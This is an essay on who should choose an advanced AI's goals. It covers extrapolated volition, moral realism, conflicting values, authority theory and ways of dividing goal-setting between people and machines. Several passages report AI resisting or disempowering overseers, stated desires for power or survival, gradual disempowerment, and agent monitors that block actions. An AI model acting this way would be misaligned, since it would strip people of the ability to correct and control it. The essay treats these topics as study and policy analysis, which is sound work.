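Yudkowsky's version starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is really in box B. Box A is Fred's decision, but box B is what he would choose if he knew the facts, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The proposal is for a superintelligence to model people's minds and estimate what humanity would want after several changes:

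1. People know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
2. They think faster and better. Somebody with an extra week to think might find a much simpler plan.
3. They become more like the people they wish they were. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is a hatred he would rather not feel. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the machine leaves it out.
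4. They grow up further together, arguing with and influencing each other as real people do.
5. The machine looks for agreement. It leaves a question open if people's future choices are unpredictable. If their wishes conflict, it considers how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them.
6. The method applies to itself. If the people in the model would want a different method, the machine switches to that one.

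The machine would also need to estimate how far to trust its results. It should be more cautious if a person's future wishes are unpredictable, contradictory, or hard for the person to understand today. Yudkowsky wants it to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the machine might stop us from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

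The result is supposed to be a starting point that could give people emergency help and design its own replacement. Yudkowsky changed his mind about some details while writing. He came to think his rules about agreement might make a bad starting method too hard to replace, and said the essay was already obsolete.

### Doing what is right

Bostrom also considers a simpler approach: telling a superintelligence to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. Designers would not have to decide how to idealise anyone's wishes, and the machine might find a moral truth that even idealised people would miss. But doing what is morally right could be terrible for us. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine might turn everything, including people, into matter arranged to produce pleasure. Bostrom notes that it could spare our galaxy and still achieve nearly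 as much good, but an instruction to do what is best would not allow that.

His "moral permissibility" proposal tries to make room for it. The machine would do what humanity's extrapolated volition favours, as long as that is morally permissible. This helps only if morality leaves some choice. If the best action is always compulsory, the two instructions require the same action.

Both instructions rely on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are no such truths, the machine has nothing to find. Bostrom suggests a fallback in which the machine follows humanity's extrapolated volition or shuts down if it concludes that moral realism is probably false.

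Extrapolated volition does not depend on moral realism, because what people would want under certain conditions is a question about psychology. If some moral argument would convince everyone who listened with an open mind, the extrapolated wishes should reflect that too. Without moral truths, though, it is harder to explain why people's idealised wishes should override their actual ones. Yudkowsky himself says that the result would have no moral authority, and that he would feel no obligation to agree with it.

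Moral truths could also exist but be very hard to find. One participant in *Dialogue*, a discussion of whether there is a natural concept of good, argues that neither people nor language models have discovered a general concept of good, and that human morals fail badly outside everyday experience. Even if a machine found moral truths, its designers would have to make it act on them, since intelligence alone does not ensure good goals.

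### What people still have to decide

Under each proposal, people still make choices that could change the result.

| | Extrapolated volition | Moral rightness | Moral permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes count | The group that designers choose to start with | Nobody's, unless morality says they do | The starting group's, within moral limits |
| How the machine idealises them | By changes that designers choose | It doesn't, but designers have to convey what "right" means | By changes that designers choose, after conveying what "permissible" means |
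| What happens in a conflict | The machine follows a rule for weighing wishes | Moral truth settles it | Moral truth rules out some options, then the machine weighs wishes |

Yudkowsky would start with all living people and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, but those left out at the start would have no say in that decision. He worries that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish, they might let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them. The rule would not harm the selfish voters, and the victims would have no vote. Bostrom similarly warns that an all-human group might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. Designers would also have to decide whether the group includes embryos and people with severe dementia.

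Giving everyone their own separate wish would avoid a tyranny of the majority, but Yudkowsky objects that it would be hard to reverse. A collective method could still lead to separate wishes for individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to change the rules that divided them. Infants would also be a problem, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and a machine that extrapolated only the infant's own mind might produce something very strange.

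The order of the changes could also matter. Suppose a nurse wishes she were more devout. If the machine first makes her more devout, she may refuse to consider arguments against her religion. If it gives her those arguments first, she may lose her faith and no longer want to be devout. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision".

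Designers also have to choose how much extra weight a strong preference gets. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If a strong preference counts eight times as much as a weak one, the minority wins 80 to 60, but if it counts only five times as much, the minority loses 50 to 60.

### When values conflict

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because some depend on factual mistakes and others on hatreds that people would prefer not to have. Wishes for everyone's good also add up across people, even if the wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out. If too much disagreement remains, he would let the machine try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants. If those fail too, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything coherent.

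Medical ethics gives some reason to doubt that knowledge brings agreement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from an ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly. The program needed one right answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about general principles as well as cases, even though they know the facts and think about them professionally. The people in Yudkowsky's model would have far more knowledge and time, but nobody knows whether that would lead them to agree.

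One person's values can also conflict. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that certain attractive principles can't all be true. The numbers below are invented to illustrate one of these proofs. A welfare of 100 means an excellent life, and a welfare just above 0 means a life barely worth living.

| World | Who lives there |
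|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a million more at 1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

World B seems no worse than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everyone is better off. D is better than C, because everybody gains. These judgments imply that D is better than A. But most people would say that a thriving population is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, which would mean that A is at least as good as D.

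Any ranking of every possible outcome must conflict with at least one of these four judgements, whether programmers wrote it or a machine learned it from people. Few hospital decisions involve a million extra people, but Eckersley thinks similar conflicts already affect systems that allocate doctors' time, because those systems trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

He recommends giving the machine uncertain objectives. It could assign a probability to each consistent ranking of the four worlds. Every such ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. The machine could instead leave some comparisons undecided, but it would have to leave at least two, because any three would imply an answer to the fourth.

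Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that a powerful machine that is certain of its open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while one that is uncertain of its objective will tolerate others unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. The problem of fully updated deference gives some reason to doubt the second claim, since even an uncertain machine can have a reason to resist people.

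The proof doesn't rule out extrapolated volition. Some philosophers accept that D is better than A, and idealised people might all come to agree with them. But the idealised people might instead resolve the conflict in different ways, which would leave the machine with a disagreement that no further facts could settle.

A machine could handle such disagreements by weighting each moral view by its probability. For example, it might be deciding whether to copy everyone into computers. It gives a 60% probability to the view that copying is worth 10 and leaving people alone is worth 9. It gives the other 40% to the view that copying kills people and is worth −100, while leaving them alone is worth 5. Copying then scores (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 100) = −34, and leaving people alone scores (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 5) = 7.4. The machine would therefore leave people alone, avoiding a possible catastrophe even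 though it thinks copying probably doesn't kill people.

The two views have no common unit. If somebody divides the second view's numbers by 100, copying scores 5.6 and leaving people alone scores 5.42, so the machine copies everyone. Eckersley argues that every attempt to trade off competing moral theories has some version of this problem.

### Training a model to do what is best for humanity

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested a very small version of indirect normativity in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They asked whether a model could learn good behaviour from roughly one principle, "do what's best for humanity". In practice they used nine versions of it, such as asking which answer somebody who deeply loves humanity would prefer. One model used these to choose between pairs of answers to 97,706 prompts. The researchers used its choices to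 train a second model to score answers, then used those scores to train an assistant.

The scoring model recognised undesirable traits, such as a stated desire for power or survival, nearly as well as a model trained on principles written for those traits. It also detected ordinary harmful content better than a model trained on human feedback. It was weakest at recognising an AI's insistence on an identity of its own, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method worked well only for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. An assistant trained on the principle alone became evasive if training went on too long, and the researchers prevented this by adding human judgements of helpfulness.

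These results are little evidence of whether a model could choose humanity's values, because most of the training questions were about what an AI should want for itself. When the researchers asked whether immigrants should be welcome, one of the new assistants replied that such decisions were up to people. It may have learned this from the principles, several of which put humanity's interests before the AI's own. The researchers also caution that a model may stop saying it wants power without becoming safer.

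Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the AI decides what "good for humanity" means. Its interpretation will depend on its training data and probably vary by language and era. If the model were trained on the books of 1800, the method could preserve the errors it was supposed to correct. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such a bias would be hard to detect before anyone used the model.

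Later researchers turned the principle into a rule for robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) both use "Do what is best for humanity" as a baseline to compare with other sets of rules.

Extrapolated volition would also require a machine to know what people think now. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) compares two models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 good, bad and neutral situations. The predictions correlated closely with the ratings but were clearly off for 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions better and bad actions worse than people did. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Predicting what the same people would think after fifty years of growth is much harder, and nobody has the answers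 needed to check such predictions.

### Whether people could check the answer

People seem to like the moral advice that machines give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' questions in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings need "a grain of salt", given how hard the dilemmas are.

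People's preference for AI moral reasoning could come partly from how it is written. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above people's. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the model's style explains its advantage. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* controls for style by matching the writing of GPT-4 and Appiah on 20 dilemmas, and reports that the quality of the advice and knowing its source both affect trust.

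Even with style removed, ratings can't show that advice is correct, because raters judge it by their own values. When most people thought it was kind to hide a cancer diagnosis, they would have rated an adviser who recommended silence highly and found one who recognized the mistake cold.

Models have also changed their moral advice without anyone showing that the new advice was better. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on the wording of the question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* finds that its advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total good and less to individual rights. This change could be moral progress or the result of different training data, and a survey of users would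 show only whether they liked it.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the machine's planned future and approve or reject it. But he also imagines showing Americans in 1800 the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to that. A judge today could reject a good future for similar reasons.

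Suppose half of the machine's possible answers are good, and the judge approves 40% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved answer is then 80% likely to be good, up from 50%, but the judge has rejected 60% of the good answers. The good answers it rejects would tend to be those that correct the judge's own mistakes, and finding such corrections was the reason for asking the machine.

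Repeated attempts weaken the check. If every version of the method gave a bad answer, the judge would have a 27% chance of approving at least one of three and an 81% chance of approving at least one of sixteen. Yudkowsky would limit designers to about three attempts, because if they keep searching until they see a future they like, they are choosing it themselves.

### Answers that nobody can undo

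If the machine is powerful enough to resist correction, a mistake in its ultimate values could last forever. One response is to delay letting the machine choose them until people understand the method better. Suppose that using the method now has a 70% chance of producing good values, worth 100, and a 30% chance of producing permanent bad ones, worth 0. The expected value is 70. If fifty years of research would raise the chance of good values to 90%, and the delay would lose benefits worth 1, the expected value of waiting is 89.

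But somebody less careful might build such a machine in the meantime. If that outcome has a value of 0, waiting is better only when its probability is below about 21%. The case for delay therefore depends on whether other developers will wait too.

Another response is to keep the values open to revision. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) says that fixed values could lock in a moral error, but values that change freely could drift until we would no longer recognise them as moral. It proposes keeping a few fundamental principles fixed and building in ways to correct the rest.

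Yudkowsky's method can be revised at first, since it can replace itself with whatever people would prefer, including something permanent. He guesses that its successor will contain a bill of rights, and that this might bind all later systems even if humanity changes its mind. Such a bill could prevent atrocities, but people would have to choose its contents before they had finished correcting their own values. If asked in 1800 which principle should never change, many Americans would have named the right to property, which for slaveholders included owning people.

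## Who is entitled to set the goal

Even if a machine could avoid mistakes like the slaveholders' and would choose better goals than any board or parliament, people might still object that the choice is theirs. Whether they are right depends on what gives anyone the authority to decide for others. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that better judgement can be enough for this authority in many matters, while David Estlund denies that it is enough in politics.

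### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defines authority as a right to give orders that other people have a duty to obey. His "service conception" holds that subjecting one person's will to another's in this way is justified only if the authority serves the people it commands. A manager who takes advice from the hospital's software weighs it against everything else she knows. If the software has authority over her, she follows its order instead of weighing it, even when her own reasoning favors a different choice.

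The best-known part of the theory is the normal justification thesis. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains it as the claim that an authority is legitimate only if people would act better on the reasons they already have by trying to follow its orders than by not trying to.

Suppose the manager chooses between two theatre lists each day. Over 100 days, she would pick the better list 70 times and the software would pick it 85 times (invented figures). They disagree on 25 days, and the software is right on 20 of them. If she follows the software only when she agrees with it, she will be right on 70 days. To be right on 85, she has to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong.

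Raz also requires an authority to base its orders on the reasons that already apply to the people under it. Software that chose theatre lists to sell more of its maker's implants would fail this requirement, even if the lists happened to suit the patients.

Raz's independence condition limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. He values autonomy and thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and relationships they choose. Software might therefore have authority over a nurse about drug doses but not about whom to marry, even if the marriages it arranged would last longer.

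In his 2006 article, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they can't reliably tell whom to obey. Kirby argues that this conflicts with other parts of Raz's work. If the requirement holds, people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgement, because they have judged whom to obey. If it doesn't, a government may act on true beliefs about the good life that its citizens reject, which Raz also wants to allow. Placani criticises the requirement itself in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Under the requirement, even a machine with excellent values would have no authority to impose them, because nobody can yet check a machine's choice of ultimate values.

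### Why being right may not be enough

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. Suppose a pension adviser always chooses better investments than you do. You would be foolish to ignore her, but you wouldn't wrong her by doing so, and she would have no right to demand that you obey.

Estlund (2007) similarly argues in *Democratic Authority* that political expertise does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors usually know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, but in Estlund's view that does not entitle those who know best to rule instead.

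In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He disqualifies people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who believe their own race has a right to rule others. But a view can be qualified and still be false. Estlund gives the example of a pope who really knows God's will. Atheists would be mistaken to doubt him, but their mistake wouldn't make it permissible to coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

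A patient might similarly distrust a machine because a company trained it on data that no outsider has seen. The patient could be wrong about the machine without being crazy or vicious, so the doubt would probably defeat the machine's claim to rule.

Estlund still cares about the quality of decisions. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, he argues, people could toss a coin and save the cost of elections. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to reach the right verdict and people can see that they do.

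Suppose voters choose the better of two policies 60% of the time, a coin 50% and a machine 80%. Estlund would prefer the vote to the coin because the vote is more accurate. He would also prefer the vote to the machine, even though the voters would get 20 more decisions wrong in every 100, as long as some qualified people could reject the claim that the machine knows best.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that is the wrong way round. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that knowing best is a much more satisfactory reason to rule than being in the majority, and he suspects that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The suspicion has some merit, because Estlund doesn't give a full list of disqualified views, and adding "refuses to trust well-tested machines" to the list would produce the opposite result.

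Evidence could also change the result. People can reasonably doubt a machine's judgement on tax policy today, but after fifty years of success that anyone could check, the same doubt might seem as unreasonable as doubting that germs cause disease. Estlund also argues that people can be under an authority they never accepted if refusing it would have been wrong. He has juries and democratic governments in mind, but a machine with a long enough public record might also gain this kind of authority.

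### A career, a company target and a health budget

Raz and Estlund disagree partly because they are concerned with different things people could lose by handing over a choice. Suppose a machine chose the same goals as the people it replaced. The outcomes would be the same, so any remaining objection would have to be about the value of choosing for oneself or the need for somebody to answer for the choice.

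Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to retrain as a teacher. A machine might well be better than she is at predicting which career would make her happy, since people are often wrong about this. Chi and colleagues found that people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves, but that finding is about outcomes. The independence condition would apply even if she worked just as hard at the machine's goal, because choosing a career is part of making a life her own. She can still ask for the machine's opinion and take it, and Raz thinks that following someone else's judgement can be a wise use of autonomy. Estlund's test hardly matters here, because she can consent to the machine's guidance and withdraw her consent whenever she likes. She also bears most of the consequences herself, so few other people are owed a justification.

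A company target is easier to delegate. Suppose a furniture maker lets software choose sales or profit margins as this year's target. Few employees define their lives by that choice, though a founder who started the company to make chairs that last a century might. Employees have also agreed to work towards the company's lawful targets, and they can leave. If the software chooses well, Raz and Estlund could both accept the arrangement. But if a target leads to unsafe chairs, customers and shareholders still need somebody to answer for it, and software can't pay compensation or be dismissed.

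Public policy is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a health ministry can pay for either 40,000 cataract operations or 10,000 hip replacements. If following an AI system's choice would help people act better on the reasons they already have, Raz's normal justification thesis favours letting the system decide. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz's theory can't fully explain the authority of democratic decisions, because that authority doesn't depend only on how sound the decisions are. Someone who thinks the system gives too little weight to pain may be reasonable, and can't easily leave the country to escape the decision.

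Parliament could vote to follow the machine's recommendations. The recommendations would then get their authority from the vote, and a later parliament could withdraw it. Voters could also remove the minister who bought the software. Delegation raises fewer objections when the ministry has already set the aim and the software only works out the method, such as the dose of a vaccine. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, want societies to keep choosing the aims of AI systems. For example, they think a society, not programmers alone, should decide whether self-driving cars put passengers or pedestrians first in a crash.

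### Someone to answer for the choice

The need for an answerable person has already come up in law. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that an institution is responsible for any standard its systems state, and so must specify who may set and revise those standards. They sort tasks into five tiers by the oversight they need. One tier covers choosing goals, as in research agendas, product definition, policy goals and curriculum design. Here AI can analyse and advise, but an authorised principal must set and revise the goal. Another tier covers decisions such as medical sign-off and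 court judgments, where the rules require a person to take responsibility.

Li and colleagues argue, in part, that a system's own record can't always show whether it is still pursuing the authorised goal. Suppose the software at two hospitals has identical logs, which list its goal as "treat the sickest first". One hospital's board still supports that goal. The other board replaced it last night, but nobody updated the software. A monitor that reads only the logs has to return the same result for both hospitals, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same logs won't help. Li and colleagues use "anchor" for any point where the missing information or judgement enters from outside.

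They also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step has a probability *p* of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all *L* steps are right is *p* to the power of *L*. At 95% per step, a run of up to 13 steps is more likely than not to contain no errors. At 99%, the limit rises to 68 steps, so people can check less often as machines improve.

None of this proves that a person has to choose the goal. Another machine could read the board's minutes and detect the change, and Li and colleagues accept that machines can do much of the checking. They reserve the choice of goal for people because they consider only systems that serve human purposes, and define the principal as whoever has authority to set the goal. They leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate, a question on which Raz and Estlund disagree.

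Human approval can also achieve very little. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Keeping a person involved can therefore make the outcome worse. It may also fail to provide real accountability if the person lacks the time, evidence or power to change the decision. For example, a manager who has to approve 400 targets in one morning may simply take the blame for them.

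### The power to choose again

Even if nobody has a right to set the goal, people may want to keep the ability to do so. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. This includes being able to change a goal that has failed or that people no longer want. By this definition, a hospital board has little control if it can't change the targets its software always hits, or if it can choose any target but never reaches one.

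AI can widen control by bringing more goals within reach. Chin and colleagues give the pre-AI example of sending someone to the Moon, which was not a plausible goal for most of history but was by the middle of the twentieth century. Their distinction between levels of goal also matters here. A hospital that lets software choose its weekly targets may gain control over its larger purpose if its managers spend the time they save thinking about what the hospital is for.

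They also describe ways AI can weaken people's control. Recommendation systems may lead people to replace productive goals with unproductive ones, and people who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to make decisions themselves. People can also lose control without a machine gaining it, as when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court.

The most far-reaching version of this worry is gradual disempowerment. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that small advances in AI could leave people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, without a sudden takeover. Incentives could pull the economy, culture and governments away from what people want. For example, a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If machines do most of the work and those taxes supply only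 5% of revenue, that reason is much weaker, even if the constitution hasn't changed.

This is a problem for anyone who judges delegation one decision at a time, an approach the normal justification thesis encourages. Better decisions could justify each handover, even if the handovers together left people with too little influence to reverse any of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's own.

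Some critics of the wider worry about losing control say that humanity can't lose control because it never had it. A related view holds that outsiders can't control complex social systems. Chin and colleagues reply that imperfect steering is still meaningful control. Voters who can remove a government every few years have some control over it, even if they can't direct the economy. Nyholm argued in 2022 that control over oneself is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery. This objection applies less to people who want to keep setting their own goals than to people who want to dominate machines that might have interests of their own.

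A more direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with loyal AI systems could use them to notice the trend and resist it. That might work for a government deciding how far to rely on machines. It would help a hospital competing with twenty others less, if the hospitals that let software set their targets had shorter waits and attracted more patients. The hospital's board might see where this was leading and still let software set its targets, because it would lose patients by refusing alone and wouldn't stop the others.

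## Ways of dividing goal-setting between people and machines

A hospital board that feels it has to use software to set targets can still decide how much of the choice to hand over. It has at least six options between writing every target itself and accepting whatever the software picks, and it can combine them. The options catch different human mistakes, and each can fail.

### Suggestions, proposals and limits

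The software's smallest role is to check for objectives the managers have left out. They write their own list, and the software compares it with the hospital's records and other hospitals' lists. This deals with omissions like those Bond and colleagues found among students, who left out roughly half of the objectives that mattered to them. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that AI could also infer candidate goals from people's documents, meetings and messages. They warn that this evidence is mostly about the past, so it may reflect work that a department's managers want to stop.

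Reminders also work only if people read them. Suppose the software adds 40 suggestions in random order, and only 4 of them matter. Managers who read the first 10 will find 1 of the 4 on average. Reminders do little about a bad proxy such as "average wait", because it is already on the list, and a dishonest manager can ignore them.

The software could instead propose a complete goal, such as "miss no more than one urgent case a week, then shorten the average wait", for a person to accept, change or reject. With enough data, it might also detect that a proxy is failing, as the cost score did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Molinaro and colleagues want such systems to record where each goal came from and to treat an inferred goal as provisional until somebody endorses it. They cite research showing that AI systems shape people's requirements in ways people don't always recognise. Without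 a record, a manager might come to believe the software's goal was her own idea and stop questioning it.

Under the next arrangement, managers set limits and the software makes its own choices within them. The limits rule out the worst results of a badly written goal, but the software may go right up to them. Suppose the managers allow up to 3 missed urgent cases a week and ask for the shortest average wait. One plan has a wait of 18 minutes and 3 missed cases, and another has a wait of 19 minutes and none. The software picks the first plan, missing three urgent cases to shorten the average wait by one minute. Under this limit, the first three missed cases don't count against a plan and a fourth rules it out, which is not how any manager sees them. Managers can also fail to state a limit, such as the one on patients' privacy that Chen and colleagues' agents broke.

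### Questions, vetoes and a growing record

Software that asks when it is unsure needs a way to decide which questions are worth a manager's time. Molinaro and colleagues say clarification matters most when the plausible interpretations would lead to substantially different actions. A manager who says "keep Thursday light" could mean fewer operations or shorter ones. The software doesn't need to ask if both interpretations produce the same theatre list, but it should check if one of them postpones a six-hour cancer operation.

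Asking questions helps a model detect vague goals and orders that don't match what the person meant, and developers can train models to do this. Molinaro and colleagues describe a project called CollabLLM, which rewarded a model for its estimated effect on a whole simulated conversation. This encouraged the model to clarify what the user wanted before answering, which can improve its performance on the task. But a model that is confidently wrong still won't ask, and if a model asks constantly, people may start clicking "yes" without reading.

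A veto guards against bad intent and the most harmful goal errors, and it needs less justification than substitution does. Anthropic already uses a kind of veto on its own agents. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by the agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. These figures don't show how many of the blocks were correct or how many harmful actions got through. A veto over managers would also need a person to hear their appeals, since otherwise the software's decisions to block would be final.

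The sixth arrangement is to widen the software's scope as its record grows. It might choose targets for one ward, then for a department, then for the whole hospital. This lets the managers compare its choices with their own while mistakes still do little harm, but it can be hard to tell how much of the record is the software's own work. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose the hospital's software ends up with a good target in 45 weeks out of 50, but the managers corrected it in 26 of those weeks. It succeeded without correction in only 19 weeks, or 38%. Its success rate without help would probably be between 38% and 90%, because some of the corrections may have been unnecessary.

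People also need to be able to narrow the scope again, but the work may move elsewhere when they do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. Similarly, if a hospital stops one program from setting targets, its staff may ask another program that has no track record.

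### Why approval can become a formality

Several of these arrangements rely on a person to reject a bad goal. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how well experts reject bad advice. It had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A manager approving next year's target has nothing as definite as a mammogram to check it against.

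Explaining the machine's reasons may not improve decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their joint decisions more accurate. Features that force people to stop and think can reduce this reliance, but users find them less convenient.

People don't always accept a machine's advice. Wheeler and colleagues also describe clinicians who accepted only parts of an AI's treatment recommendations, and people who relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed humans. An approver who has lost trust in the software could therefore carelessly reject good goals.

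The amount of work to review is a separate problem. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or nearly 25 hours of agent work for each person's eight-hour day. If checking an hour of agent work took ten minutes (an invented figure), checking all of it would take each person more than four hours a day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

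Machines can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Mint reports that another system at the company flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. This may be the best use of people's time, but they then judge only the cases that machines have selected.

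A hospital could test its approval process by occasionally including a proposal with a known fault, such as a target that leaves out urgent cases. If the managers catch only 3 out of 20 of these, their approval offers very little protection.

### Exploring goals in separate branches

An approver who sees a single proposal may not realise what else was possible. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, describe a pattern called "branch and compare goals" that addresses this. It starts from the current goal and creates separate branches, each with a different goal or priority. Prototypes or simulations then show what would probably happen under each one. People compare the results, decide whether to keep or revise the goal, and record their reasons. Nothing in the branches affects the working system until the proper decision-maker has authorised a revised goal and somebody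 has checked it against the relevant constraints.

Zhu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a community choosing between local energy schemes. One branch prioritizes energy output and the other gives more weight to preserving land. Both use the same forecasting model and assumptions, so any difference between the plans comes from the goals. Participants may choose either branch or reject both. To test participants' understanding, whether or not they agree with the winning plan, the researchers suggest asking them to explain a trade-off they haven't seen before and to describe fairly why somebody might disagree with them.

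Branches could have helped the hospital managers who stopped adjusting their penalty for missed urgent cases at 1.5 minutes. They could have tried penalties of 1.5 and 2 minutes in separate branches on a year of past data. If the branches had produced different schedules for some weeks, the managers could have compared them and chosen the ones they preferred. Branches can also reveal that a goal omits something, when a plan scores well but everybody dislikes it. They help less with misprediction, because reading that a plan would miss three urgent cases is very different from meeting the families.

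Whoever chooses the branches strongly influences the result. If the software offers five ways to shorten waits and none to improve care at home, the managers may never consider improving home care. Zhu and colleagues recommend presenting contrasting framings and letting people reject every option. They also accept that branching takes time, and that asking people directly is simpler when their goals are stable and well understood.

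Parts of the pattern already exist. Google's What-If Tool lets users change how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed case and see how a classifier's results change. LangGraph, a tool for building agents, can restart an agent from a saved point and send it down a different path. Zhu and colleagues warn that replaying an agent's work can repeat its external actions, so a hospital exploring a hypothetical schedule could text real patients to cancel their operations. They have not tested the full pattern. They judged their own designs on imagined cases and found that an ordinary planning assistant with saved versions and an approval process might do just as well.

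### What developers prescribe

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both allow refusal much more readily than substitution.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as it stood at the end of 2025, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by those of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. A model should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, but it may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the document itself. It must not adopt other goals, such as preserving itself or enforcing laws and morality, as ends in themselves. It also may not use the document's high-level aims to justify overriding the ranking. Under these rules, hospital software could refuse to falsify a waiting list but could not decide on its own to punish the manager who asked.

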